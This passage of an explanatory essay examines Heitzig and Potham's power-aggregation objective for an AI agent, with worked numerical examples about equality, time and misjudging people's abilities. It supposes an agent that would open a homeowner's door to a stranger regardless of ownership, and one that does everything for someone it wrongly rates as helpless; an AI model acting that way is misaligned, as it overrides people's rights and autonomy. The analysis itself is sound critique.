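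### Whether power should be equal

The total rises if the most powerful person gains and nobody loses, so the agent has no reason to reduce anyone's power just to make people equal. But the total does favour moving power towards whoever has least, which isn't always appropriate.

Suppose a homeowner has eight options at home, and a stranger outside has two. Letting the stranger in would leave the homeowner with six and give the stranger four. The total would rise from 0.68 to 1.26 bits, so the agent would open the door. It might keep the door shut if it looked further ahead and understood that everyone loses when nobody can lock their home. But most people would say the homeowner has the right to refuse even if no wider harm would follow. The formula doesn't account for ownership or similar rights, except where ignoring them reduces someone's power.

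The time at which we compare people also matters. A child has less power than a parent today but may have more in thirty years. Heitzig and Potham's main formula adds up power across people at each moment and then over time. In an appendix, they describe a version that first calculates a long-term score for each person and then combines the scores. They chose the main version for practical reasons, including ease of use in training, so their choice doesn't settle which comparison is fairer.

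### Mistakes about people

An agent that overestimates someone's abilities will underestimate their claim to its help. Suppose the bystander uses a wheelchair and can't get through the gap beside the cabinet. They have one option, but the agent assumes they have three. It calculates a total of 1.13 bits and leaves the cabinet there, although the true total is −0.17 bits and putting the cabinet against the far wall would give 1 bit.

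A stronger preference for the least powerful can make such mistakes worse. Overestimating someone's power by 3 bits divides the weight on any small gain to them by 8 when $\xi=1$ and by 512 when $\xi=3$. These mistakes are most likely to harm people whose limits differ most from the norm built into the model, who are often the people the formula is meant to protect.

Underestimating people's abilities also causes problems. An agent that wrongly rates someone as helpless will put their needs first and may do everything for them, and over time they may become less able to manage alone. Heitzig and Potham note that a model used to make decisions sometimes changes the behaviour it predicts. In that case, checking the agent's predictions against what people later do would not reveal the original mistake.
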